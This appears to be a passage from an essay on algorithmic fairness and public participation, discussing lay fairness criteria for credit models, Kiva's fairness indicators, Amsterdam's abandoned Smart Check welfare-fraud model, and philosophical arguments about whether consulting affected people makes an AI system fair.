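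If people generally defended the systems that judge them, we would not expect them to set limits this strict. But 29 of the 30 people recruited had a degree, and 16 had never applied for a loan. They were asked to look for unfairness and had nothing to lose by setting a strict limit. People who believe they deserved to be turned down by a bank might answer differently. The researchers also left four of the 30 out of the analysis because those four wanted the bank to judge everyone by ability to repay and did not compare results between groups. These four might have accepted gaps that the others rejected.

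Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, gave 18 people more freedom to define fairness. Participants first described fairness in their own words and read cards that explained eight standard measures. They then wrote their own criteria. Software could immediately test many of these on a credit model, and the researchers wrote code to test the rest.

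The participants produced 47 criteria. Fifteen used a standard measure unchanged, eight combined several measures, and six were new measures of the model's results. One participant wanted mistaken approvals to be equally likely for foreign workers and other applicants when both had bad credit and short loans. Three people independently arrived at the false negative rate (here, the share of creditworthy applicants who are rejected), which none of the cards listed. People without training can evidently turn a moral concern into a precise test, at least with a researcher present.

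The other 18 criteria concerned how the model should use its inputs, and ten of them banned features such as gender. Such a ban can fail if the model can still use proxy attributes, as in the invented wage example.

Most participants in this study set limits between 0 and 20 per cent. That range includes the limits experts use, so it is less clear that these participants were stricter. Someone who objects to one disparity may also accept another. One participant, who reported an earlier rejection for being an immigrant, did not want the model to use gender but could understand "a little bias" by age, because some age groups are riskier. This may be a reasonable view of risk rather than system justification.

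### Criteria without results

Participants in both credit studies judged an existing model. Nobody built a new one to meet their criteria, so we don't know who would have received credit under such a model. Suppose a bank approves 80 of 100 creditworthy men and 70 of 100 creditworthy women, and people set a limit of five percentage points on the gap. The bank can meet the limit by approving five more women or by refusing five more men, and the second option helps no women.

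Strict limits can also be hard to check. The researchers in the first credit study tested their model on 200 people. If 25 of them are creditworthy members of one group, one extra mistake raises that group's error rate by four percentage points, which is enough to exceed a limit of 3.2 points. A bank would need far more data to tell whether a difference in error rates came from bias or chance.

*I think this is fair* also raises the problem of combining many people's criteria. A developer could adopt the most popular features, measures and limits, but according to the paper, this might not prevent unfairness if society's values are biased. The seven voters who preferred short drives would still outvote the three who cared about need.

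The Pittsburgh project is more informative on this point than the credit studies, because the researchers ran the participants' rule on real records and measured where the food would go. Even there, nobody measured whether the people who needed food most would have eaten better.

### How to tell what people think

An organisation that wants to track perceived fairness also needs a way to measure it. For *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) held workshops with nine employees of Kiva, an American nonprofit through which people lend as little as $25 to borrowers around the world. Kiva's software recommends loans to lenders, which affects whose loans get funded. The researchers asked the employees how they would know when the recommendations were fair.

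Each workshop agreed on three indicators. The most popular were how many people go on to lend, and how often loans get funded when they are about to expire or nearly complete. Kiva can count these things, but the counts don't measure what borrowers or lenders think is fair. The employees struggled to say how to collect that information. One recalled lenders who had lost money without understanding the risk. From the lenders' point of view this was probably unfair, but the employee was not sure it was a question of fairness.

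Counting loans as a sign of fairness makes some sense, because more lending means more borrowers get money. But an employee guessed that lenders would favour a borrower with a large, clear photograph of a smiling face. If Kiva showed more such borrowers, the number of loans might rise while their distribution became less fair, because people without a good photograph would lose out.

No borrowers or lenders took part in the workshops. The researchers had no access to lenders' details for privacy reasons, and reaching borrowers in dozens of countries raised practical, linguistic and ethical difficulties. They suggest that future studies could collect views online, but warn that this might give too much weight to people who are vocal or have time to respond. A borrower who failed to get a loan and left the site would be especially easy to miss.

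## Amsterdam's welfare model, which benefit recipients opposed

Amsterdam consulted benefit recipients about a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, whereas no borrowers took part in Kiva's workshops. The recipients advised the city to abandon the model. The city instead changed parts of it and then tried it on real applicants.

### What the city wanted

Amsterdam began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019. That year, the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud among parents claiming childcare benefits. The authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

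Officials in Amsterdam wanted to avoid anything similar. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that they aimed to spare people the debt that comes from having to repay excess benefits, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

Caseworkers already reviewed every application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations found no evidence of wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to replace the caseworkers' first screening, send fewer people to the investigators, and find more of the applications with serious errors. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

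The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The final version used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. It left out sex, nationality and age, and the team tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The model, an "explainable boosting machine", adds up a separate contribution from each fact, so staff can see what raised a person's score. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. According to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official public entry for Smart Check, one employee would then check whether the case deserved investigation, a second would investigate, and a third would decide the claim.

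### What the Participation Council said

The Participation Council advised the city on welfare and work. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), the ordinance that set up the council, allowed it up to 15 members. At least a third of the seats were for benefit recipients and other clients in their own right, and the rest were for organisations that represented them. The city's executive had to weigh the council's advice explicitly but did not have to follow it.

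The team first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021, two years after design work began. According to the city's account on its research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, the team explained the model's purpose, data and bias analysis in detail, and questions and discussion followed. Two more meetings did not persuade the members. In March 2022 they formally advised the city to stop, arguing that the model would harm citizens' fundamental rights without adding much value. The table lists their three main objections.

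| Objection | What the city did afterwards | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Treating age and similar facts as signs of fraud is discriminatory | Removed age and other variables that might introduce bias | The model still scored people on personal characteristics |
| Processing so much personal data to find a few irregular applications is disproportionate | Took more care to show that it used the data responsibly | The model still processed every application |
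| The city uses algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control | Listed the model in the public register in 2023 | The elected city council had no vote before the pilot |

The members estimated that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city could reply that caseworkers already read every application, so the model would not cast suspicion on anyone who had previously escaped scrutiny. That only partly answers the objection about data, because a caseworker reading a form does not compare it with thousands of other people's records.

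The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, and development continued.

### Four ways to count mistakes

The team tested the first version in May 2022, two months after the council's advice. It ran the model on recent applications and had experts re-examine those the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* later analysed the results. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and gave them the totals.

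The table compares the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures. A mistake here means flagging someone whose application did not warrant investigation.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants flagged by mistake (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among people who did not need investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
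| Share of mistakes among the people flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and harsher on Dutch applicants by the last. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted the harm of needless investigations to fall evenly on different groups. It thought the false discovery rate had more to do with the model's efficiency than with its effect on vulnerable people.

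A weakness of the city's measure is that it can be equal for two groups while innocent people in one group are more likely to be flagged than those in the other. Dividing the second row by the third shows that 53 per cent of Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of non-Dutch applicants did not need investigating. If the city had equalised its measure, with 15 per cent of each group flagged by mistake, the chance of being flagged for an applicant who had done nothing wrong would have been 28 per cent (15/53) among Dutch applicants and 37 per cent (15/40) among non-Dutch applicants.

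All four measures also depend on an expert's view of which applications warranted investigation, and the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation.

### Reweighting the past

On the city's chosen measure, the first model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

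The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were also biased, but in the opposite direction, as they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Lighthouse Reports judged the first model more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the records contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and 40 of the Western and 60 of the non-Western applicants are labelled as worth investigating. A model trained on these records may learn to treat characteristics common among non-Western applicants as suspicious. If each of the 40 Western cases counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 non-Western cases as about 0.83, the labelled cases in each group add up to 50. Adjusting the remaining cases in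 the opposite way makes the label equally common in both groups. The city shifted its weights in the same directions as in this invented example.

After retraining, Western and non-Western applicants were about equally likely to be flagged by mistake. In internal tests, the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. The gap between full-time parents and people without children, which the city had not checked, also grew substantially. Reweighting did not remove the bias against men.

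Lighthouse Reports overstates the trade-off between measures by describing it as mathematically guaranteed when groups differ in how many people need investigating. The proofs show that an imperfect model cannot satisfy all the measures at once, but a more accurate model could narrow several gaps together.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equality between two large groups could also hide unequal treatment within them. For example, mistakes could be equally common among migrants and other applicants but much more common among migrant women than among migrant men.

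### The pilot and the decision to stop

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. This time the model was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had also been more likely to wrongly flag these groups.

The model also flagged more people than the city had intended. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people on benefits. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the 0.56 threshold was therefore too low, which the city could easily have fixed. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

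The journalists conclude that the model was biased in the pilot and no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that it seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The comparison with caseworkers is uncertain because the model replaced their screening during the pilot, according to Lighthouse Reports. Pulitzer Center, however, describes a human reviewing each application at the same time.

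Whether the bias could have been chance depends on how many mistakes the model made. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of all applicants, a 22 per cent difference would mean it wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men. Chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five. If it wrongly flagged 30 per cent, the same relative difference would mean 264 women and 216 men, a gap that chance would produce only about one time in a hundred. The result could therefore fairly be called "inconclusive", but that would not show that the model was unbiased.

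Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. His team wanted about one more year to improve it. In early November 2023 de Zwart recommended stopping, and later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot. The city council agreed on 17 April 2024, after a technical session on the model and its evaluation. The project cost an estimated €535,000, including Deloitte's fee.

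### Would an unbiased model have satisfied the council?

The city put most of its effort into equalising error rates between groups. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, said possible discrimination was one reason the council opposed the pilot, so it did care about outcome fairness. But equal error rates would have addressed only part of the council's advice.

Tests that compare groups cannot detect objections that would hold even if every group were treated alike. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks whether it would be just to detain defendants for crimes they are predicted to commit, even if the predictions showed no racial disparity. If Smart Check had wrongly flagged the same share of every group, the city would still have been using everyone's personal data to look for a small number of irregular applications,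 and the council's objection that this was disproportionate would have been just as strong.

The comparison between groups of applicants also leaves out people who never apply for welfare. Van der Vliet and other advocates thought the city should deal with other problems, such as rising living costs, the paperwork required of recipients, and officials' distrust of them. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not claimed it. Such a model could have its own biases and use much of the same data as Smart Check, which looked for people who might owe the city money. But adjusting Smart Check's training data could not have changed its purpose to finding unclaimed welfare.

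The council's objections were therefore partly about outcome fairness and partly about the system's purpose and the authority to introduce it. The complaint about democratic control had some basis. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the elected city council, learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. She felt that the city council was being informed rather than asked for its approval.

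### The city's side

Officials also had reasons to try the model for applicants' sake. Suppose caseworkers flag 70 of every 1,000 applicants, including 40 by mistake, and a better model would flag 50, including 20 by mistake. Refusing the model would then expose 20 more applicants in every 1,000 to a needless investigation. Nobody knew in March 2022 that the pilot would not show a clear improvement of this kind.

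Ending the project also left the caseworkers' bias in place. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that going back to the old process was itself a decision, and that many of de Zwart's concerns applied to caseworkers too. By June 2025, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare process.

The caseworkers' bias is a good reason to compare a new model with what it replaces. It is a weaker reason to introduce the model, because the city could instead retrain caseworkers or have a second person check their decisions. But if officials had followed the council's advice and stopped in March 2022, they might not have found the bias, because they measured it as part of building the model.

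De Koning doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check. He thought its members were too emotional and feared another scandal. But after the false accusations against parents, they had good reason to worry that welfare applicants would be falsely accused too.

### Distorted judgement and powerless consultation

Hannan and colleagues use system justification theory to argue that consulting affected people may leave an unfair rule in place. That is not what went wrong in Amsterdam, where the council defended neither the city's plan nor the existing system. When journalists asked van der Vliet about discrimination by caseworkers, she said the council had always maintained that the old system was discriminatory. The members also gave their advice two months before the test that revealed the model's heavy bias against migrants and men, so they were not repeating that finding.

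The example of one council cannot refute the weak version of the theory. Its members were also probably not typical of the city's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients. Campaigning organisations held several seats, and van der Vliet had helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s. Caricati and colleagues found that people who identify with a politicised version of their group tend to justify the system less. The ordinance also required the city to ensure that recipients did not suffer for serving on the council, a protection that an applicant answering a survey may not have.

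Larger surveys suggest the council's scepticism was not unusual among benefit recipients. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes research with more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between a human decision on benefits after a longer wait and a faster AI decision with a 5 to 30 per cent higher risk of wrongful rejection. Recipients were more reluctant to accept AI than non-recipients, who overestimated recipients' trust in it even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. The choice was hypothetical and concerned decisions on claims, not fraud checks, but the gap between the two groups gives a city another reason to ask recipients directly instead of relying on general public opinion.

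A harmful model can go ahead after consultation because the people consulted don't object, or because the organisation continues despite their objections. If they object with probability d, and the organisation then stops with probability s, the model goes ahead with probability 1 − d × s.

| | Distorted judgement | Powerless consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that people object (d) | 10% | 90% |
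| Chance that the organisation then stops (s) | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that the harmful model goes ahead | 91% | 91% |
| The same chance if people always object | 10% | 90% |
| The same chance if the organisation always stops when they object | 90% | 10% |

The harmful model almost always goes ahead in both cases, but the remedies differ. Better information or freer discussion might help people whose judgement is distorted. Neither would have helped much in Amsterdam, where the council objected clearly and the city still continued with the model for another 20 months.

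The council did have some influence, since the city removed variables that council members had criticised. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, citizen participation played a crucial role in the model's development, and the elected politicians who agreed to end the project had concerns similar to the council's. But Groot Wassink said he stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination, so it apparently ended because of the pilot results rather than the council's advice.

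The Amsterdam case counts against the idea that holding a consultation is enough, whatever the people consulted say. It is not a counterexample to the stronger sufficiency claim, because the council never judged Smart Check fair. If the city had treated the council's judgement as binding, it would have stopped before scoring any real applicant.

A veto would have protected applicants from a faulty model, but it would not have made the welfare system fair. The members would have blocked Smart Check, but they would still have had caseworkers whose decisions they also considered discriminatory. They would have needed influence over what the city worked on to change those decisions or to move money to the problems they thought more urgent.

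The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024 through Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), after an evaluation found that the Participation Council was not working properly. The decision does not mention Smart Check. A year later the city set up a successor through Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), which barred former members so that other people could have a turn. Like its predecessor, the new council can only advise, so it could not have stopped Smart Check.

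## Whether participation can be enough

A vote by Amsterdam's council to let Smart Check go ahead might not have made the model fair, even if the council had been able to block it. That depends on whether people's judgement defines fairness, is evidence of it, or only gives the city permission to act.

### When a procedure makes its result fair

Anyone who thinks that fairness consists in people's approval needs a procedure that can make its own result fair. The philosopher John Rawls described such procedures in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he distinguished three kinds of procedural justice:

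- *Perfect*: people know what a fair result looks like, and the procedure always produces it. If two people want equal slices of a cake, one can cut and the other can choose.
- *Imperfect*: people know what a fair result looks like, but no procedure guarantees it. A trial should convict only the guilty, yet even a well-run trial sometimes convicts an innocent person.
- *Pure*: there is no separate standard, so whatever the procedure produces is fair. If people freely make fair bets and nobody cheats, they have no complaint about who ends up with the money.

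Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, treat AI systems as a case of imperfect procedural justice, because there is a standard for their results that they sometimes fail to meet. The housing model fits this description because it should find people in urgent need but overlooks some of them. A lottery among people with equal need is closer to pure procedural justice.

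A vote on the housing rule could be a pure procedure only if the vote alone determined who ought to get a flat. Voters rarely believe that. They argue that illness or children should count, and these reasons for voting one way cannot depend on the result of the vote.

The outcome of even a pure procedure depends on the conditions in which it starts. Suppose Ann and Ben toss a fair coin for $1 at a time until one of them has all the money. Each player's chance of winning everything equals their share of the money at the start, so with $50 each they have even chances. If Ann first steals $40 from Ben, she starts with $90 and he with $10. His chance falls to 10 per cent, although every toss is fair and he agreed to play.

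Rawls therefore held that a procedure makes its result fair only when the background institutions are just. If many of the housing applicants have criminal records because of unequal policing, a vote to rank people with records last starts from a position like Ben's.

Rawls's requirement does not discredit every elected government, though a defender of participation may object that it would, since no election has ever started from perfectly fair conditions. An election has to give the winners authority to govern, but it does not have to make each of their policies fair.

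### The circle in fair participation

Political philosopher Nancy Fraser's standard for fair participation, participatory parity, requires social arrangements that let all adults deal with one another as peers. People need enough resources to be independent and have a voice, and the values built into institutions must give everyone equal respect. An applicant who relies on the housing office for a bed tonight, and whose staff treat them as a nuisance, lacks both independence and equal respect.

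This requirement is circular. The applicants meet to work out what a just housing policy would be, but their meeting is fair only if they already have the independence and respect that such a policy would help give them.

Voting first on how to hold the meeting does not help. Suppose 50 of the 200 applicants are retired and 150 work during the day. At a daytime meeting, 40 retired and 15 working applicants turn up, and each group votes for the time that suits it. Daytime meetings win by 40 to 15, although evening meetings would have won by 150 to 50 if everyone had voted.

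Fraser acknowledged this circularity and thought people had to break it in practice, by changing the conditions that keep some of them from taking part as equals. That is reasonable, because parity comes in degrees. A city can hold each meeting twice, pay for childcare and keep ballots secret without a complete theory of justice. But somebody still has to judge whether conditions are good enough for the vote to count, and they cannot use the vote itself to decide. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to define fairness by participation alone.

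### What people would judge in better conditions

Another approach is to define fairness by the judgement people *would* reach in good conditions. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposed a discourse principle, under which a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a rational discussion. In such a discussion, everyone can take part and question any claim, and only arguments may change people's minds.

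Ideal observer theories imagine a single judge instead. In 1952, the American philosopher Roderick Firth described a judge who knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine everyone's situation, has no personal stake and is consistent. On his account, an act is right if this judge would approve of it.

These theories tie fairness to people's judgement but allow actual people to be wrong. On Habermas's view, the queue that gave 60 of 70 flats to applicants in the north was unfair even while the applicants approved of it, because those in the south would not have accepted it if they had known about the registration dates. His principle also protects minorities better than a vote does, because a rule that puts people with criminal records last has to be acceptable to them too.

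An actual survey then no longer settles the matter, because it is only weak evidence of what applicants would think if they were informed. Suppose that 140 of the 200 applicants approve of the queue. Only 40 know about the dates, and just ten of those 40 approve. If everyone would react as the informed applicants did, approval would fall from 70 to 25 per cent. Even that figure is a guess, since the people who found out may be mainly those who had waited longest.

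Habermas insisted that people actually hold the discussion, rather than leave a philosopher to work out the answer alone, so participation still has a role. But real discussions fall short of the ideal, so their conclusions remain open to correction. Even ideal conditions may not produce agreement. Ruth and Omar, for example, could agree on all the facts about schools and still define merit differently. A definition that requires freedom from domination also needs an account of domination, which already contains part of a theory of justice.

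Software has to work with the preferences people actually have. In *Beyond Predictions*, Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025) describe a system that represents each stakeholder's preferences as scores from 0 to 1 for every possible action and outcome. The system predicts the likely outcomes, estimates how well each action would suit each stakeholder, and applies a formula to find a compromise. Vineis and colleagues assume that the scores are genuine and that nobody distorts them for strategic reasons.

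An honest score can still reflect an adaptive preference. Suppose two people live in equally bad hostels and one flat is free. Both score the flat 0.9. One scores their hostel 0.2, while the other, who has stopped hoping for anything better, scores theirs 0.8. If the formula adds up the scores, housing the first person yields 1.7 (0.9 + 0.8) and housing the second yields 1.1 (0.9 + 0.2), so the first person gets the flat and the one who has got used to the hostel stays there.

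### When testimony should outweigh a measurement

The case for asking affected people is stronger if their judgements are evidence. Standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed in the 1980s, holds that disadvantaged people can come to understand parts of society that others miss. For example, a live-in maid has to learn how her employer's family thinks, while the family doesn't have to learn how she thinks.

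Most standpoint theorists think people gain this understanding by comparing their experiences and thinking critically about them, not automatically by being poor or excluded. The theory is therefore compatible with evidence that some disadvantaged people defend rules that harm them. It also gives a housing office a reason to let applicants talk to one another instead of sending each a questionnaire.

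Medicine offers some practical support. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began involving patients in its decisions in 1988, after people with AIDS demanded that their experience be considered in disputes over drug trials. Lenhart (2026), in *The Federal Government Should Pilot a Decision Subject Representative Program for AI*, reports that patient representatives often ask questions nobody else would have raised, and that clinicians have changed their thinking after hearing from them. These are mostly the impressions of FDA staff, and they do not show how often the agency made a better decision as a result.

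Testimony should outweigh a statistical measure when it reveals something the measure leaves out. Suppose a housing office identifies urgent cases from a form that asks about violence at home, and by that count its model misses 20 per cent of urgent cases in every group. Women in a shelter explain that they left the question blank because their partners could see the form. The equal error rates do not refute their account, because the office calculated those rates from the same form.

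Measurements are usually better evidence than applicants' impressions of how a system treats large numbers of people, because no applicant can see most of the other cases. If shelter residents believe that most flats go to the north, but complete records show 35 in each district, the office should trust the records. It should also ask what gave the residents that impression, because they may have noticed another problem, such as the better flats being in the north.

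Objections and approval may deserve different weights, because when people approve too readily, their objections are more informative. In the invented example of 200 proposed models, half of them fair, the applicants' approval raised the chance that a model was fair from 50 to only 60 per cent. The applicants objected to ten fair models and 40 unfair ones, so an objection raised the chance that a model was unfair from 50 to 80 per cent.

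The opposite holds if people object whenever they lose, because their approval is then stronger evidence than their objections. If the applicants objected to 70 of the fair models and 90 of the unfair ones, an objection would raise the chance of unfairness only to 56 per cent (90/160), while approval would raise the chance of fairness to 75 per cent (30/40). Both patterns are realistic. Some people accept bad treatment, and others rate a system lower after an unfavourable result, as the workers who failed the Mechanical Turk test did. The office can find out which pattern fits its own applicants by checking a sample of the decisions they have judged.

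### A right to take part

Wielinga and Buijsman argue that affected people should have a say even when it does not improve the results. If better outcomes were the only reason to consult people, an agency could stop as soon as its experts did better on their own. Wielinga and Buijsman instead base the case for democratic AI on relations between people, arguing that a procedure should treat those it affects as equals whatever its results.

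One of Wielinga and Buijsman's arguments starts from how people respond to being heard. When officials listen to people and show concern for their needs, people learn that their community values them, which supports their self-respect. Wielinga and Buijsman cite an experiment in which groups could discuss an algorithm's division of goods and change it. Eighty per cent of the groups changed nothing, but having this control still made participants see the process as fairer. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that the participants may have found that no better division was available.

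The disputed step in this argument is the one from what people perceive as fair to what is fair. The experiments show that people value a hearing, but a separate argument has to show that they are right to value it and that it makes the procedure fairer as well as more pleasant.

The other argument, which draws on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, provides such a reason. Young holds that people are dominated if others can set the conditions of their actions and they have no control over those others in return. Civil servants who design a fraud model decide which applicants must hand over their bank records, while the applicants have no comparable control over the civil servants. Giving applicants a share in the decision makes the relationship more equal. Wielinga and Buijsman conclude that affected groups, especially oppressed ones, need representation and that decision-makers must give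 their views due weight.

This is a good argument for a right to take part, but it does not show that taking part is enough. Wielinga and Buijsman say that justice requires more than a fair procedure, because the outcome must also be compatible with treating people as equals. They accept that a system ordered by an elected government might not dominate people, but think it could still oppress a group whose views nobody heard. They also doubt that majority voting is enough. On their account, a 150 to 50 vote to rank people with criminal records last would not make the ranking fair to the 50.

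Wielinga and Buijsman say that procedural justice can sometimes outweigh the best outcome, but they leave open how much a better procedure is worth. Suppose that the experts' model overlooks ten people in urgent need of housing, while the model that applicants helped to design overlooks 15. The five additional people left without a home could reasonably ask whether the better procedure justifies that result.

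### Himmelreich's objections

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes the call to involve more people, more deeply, in decisions about AI. He argues that such participation is weakly justified, duplicates existing institutions, uses so many resources that it leads to injustice, encourages moral oversights, and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate the call.

The charge of weak grounds concerns when the burdens of democracy are justified. According to *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024), Himmelreich thinks they could be justified where power is coercive, where its effects are pervasive, or where people share a system of co-operation. He denies that AI itself creates any of these conditions. For example, a court that uses a risk score was already coercive before it adopted the software. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI is coercive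 in a broader sense, because nobody in a modern society can opt out of it.

Wielinga and Buijsman's reply that people cannot opt out does not show that affected people must be consulted about each model. People cannot opt out of electricity either, which is a reason to regulate power companies but not to convene a panel for every substation. Their example of social networks and search engines is better, because these services could not affect so many people without algorithms. The dispute matters little for a public housing office, which already has great power over applicants and so owes them a justification whether a model or a clerk ranks them.

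Himmelreich can object that participation duplicates what elected politicians already provide. Wielinga and Buijsman respond that laws leave many important choices open. A law that requires AI-generated text to carry a watermark, for instance, is not a democratic decision that companies may replace translators with AI. In Amsterdam, officials chose which error measure to equalise, and the elected council had no vote before the pilot. Himmelreich proposes making administrative and executive decisions more democratic, which might have fixed this without a separate body for benefit recipients.

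The objection about resources is stronger than supporters of participation often acknowledge. The Brussels panel on electricity rationing took about 480 hours of residents' time. A city with 30 decision systems would need 14,400 hours to run one such panel for each. Several of those systems may judge the same benefit recipients, who would then receive the most invitations and often have the least time or money to spare. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and focusing mainly on governance, meaning whether and on what terms to use a system. Helping to design a system takes more work and gives people less control.

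Supporters also promise better outcomes, which exposes them to Himmelreich's objection that participation is the wrong response to injustice. *Position: The Right to AI* (2025), for example, argues that inclusive structures can better address biases, but a majority can vote for a biased rule. Lin (2024), in *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, accepts that majority rule may shut out marginalised people and strengthen existing hierarchies, but argues that Himmelreich's objection mainly targets democracy understood as elections or vote-counting and so has less force against deliberation.

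In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight sceptical arguments that they consider misconceptions, but grant that democratising AI may have drawbacks. A housing office can value participation while accepting that it is a poor substitute for checking who gets the flats.

### Consultation without power

Many critics of participation want more participation, or at least more power for those who take part. They often use the ladder of participation that Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst, described in 1969. On the lowest rungs, officials manipulate people or educate them into agreement. On the middle rungs, which Arnstein called tokenism, officials inform and consult people but remain free to ignore them. On the highest rungs, people share decisions with officials or make them alone. Amsterdam's Participation Council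 was on the middle rungs.

Maas and Moreno Inglés describe two warnings about the lower part of the ladder. Mona Sloane and colleagues object to "participation-washing", in which developers take people's time and knowledge and use their presence to make a project look respectable. Abeba Birhane and colleagues warn that companies can use participation for their own profit, and compare this with colonial rulers who took over local structures of authority to make their rule look legitimate.

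Taking part can also harm people directly. Wielinga and Buijsman discuss an example from the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus. An institution invites people of colour to talk about everyday slights, then asks them to prove that each one was not a misunderstanding. They can take part, but the rules of the discussion make their evidence almost impossible to accept. A welfare recipient who describes humiliating home visits to a panel of auditors might have the same experience.

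Maas and Moreno Inglés argue that real control includes the option to refuse a system altogether, which developers seldom offer. They think such control requires legal rights, and possibly different ownership of AI companies, because participants without legal power depend on the developer's goodwill. Lin warns of "democracy washing", in which companies use the phrase "democratizing AI" for anything from cheaper software to shared decisions, which discourages people from looking closely at who holds power.

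These critics have found a real defect in many projects. Maas and Moreno Inglés say that participation does not prove empowerment. But even empowered participants can have distorted or selfish judgement, so empowerment does not prove that the result is fair. For example, applicants at the top of Arnstein's ladder could still vote to put people with criminal records last.

Critics who worry about tokenism want affected people's judgements to count for more, while critics who cite system justification give reasons to trust those judgements less.

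### Who can identify background injustice

Anyone who discounts people's approval because of background injustice has to explain who identified the injustice. If a theorist or an official did, people who live under unjust conditions must rely on the judgement of those who mostly do not. This invites the charge of paternalism, and it also raises a problem of evidence, because the theorist's or official's judgement could be distorted too.

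People who suffer an injustice have often been the ones to name it. In the mid-1970s Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University because a professor kept making unwanted sexual advances. She gave "personal" reasons when she claimed unemployment benefit, and the authorities turned her down. She later met other women with similar experiences, and their group settled on the term "sexual harassment". The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the case to show how people can lack the concepts they need to understand what is happening to them.

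A survey of the same women a year earlier might have recorded few complaints, since each would have answered alone and without a name for the problem. The case therefore supports both sides. Individual answers can miss an injustice, as critics of perceived fairness say, but affected women identified this one themselves after comparing experiences.

Critics can let anyone raise a suspicion of injustice, give particular attention to those who live under the rule, and then test the suspicion with evidence that everybody can examine. But they cannot accept majority approval as a reason to end the inquiry. If six of the 200 applicants say that outreach workers took a year to reach them, the office should check the registration dates even if the other 194 are content. It need not assume that the 194 are deceiving themselves, since they may never have seen the dates.

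This answer has limits. Nobody may notice an injustice, or the people who notice it may be afraid to speak. Evidence cannot settle every disagreement about justice either. Even with better policing data, applicants could disagree about how far the housing rule should allow for the causes of crime. A critic who sides with six applicants against 194 on such a question has no special authority and has to persuade the others like anyone else.

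### Four ways to support participation

Several proposals supplement participation. *Fairness* (Curto and Comim, 2023) combines an agreement among stakeholders with a minimum standard for outcomes. Hannan and colleagues want social theory about each attribute that a model uses. Lin discusses panels of randomly chosen citizens who learn about an issue and deliberate. Lenhart, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes standing representatives of the people whom AI systems judge.

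| Addition to participation | Problem it addresses | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum outcome standard | People may agree on a rule that harms a group | Who chooses the standard? |
| Social theory about each attribute | A neutral-looking fact may carry an old injustice | Whose theory counts when theories conflict? |
| Informed deliberation | People may answer without facts or discussion | Who sets the agenda, and must anyone follow the result? |
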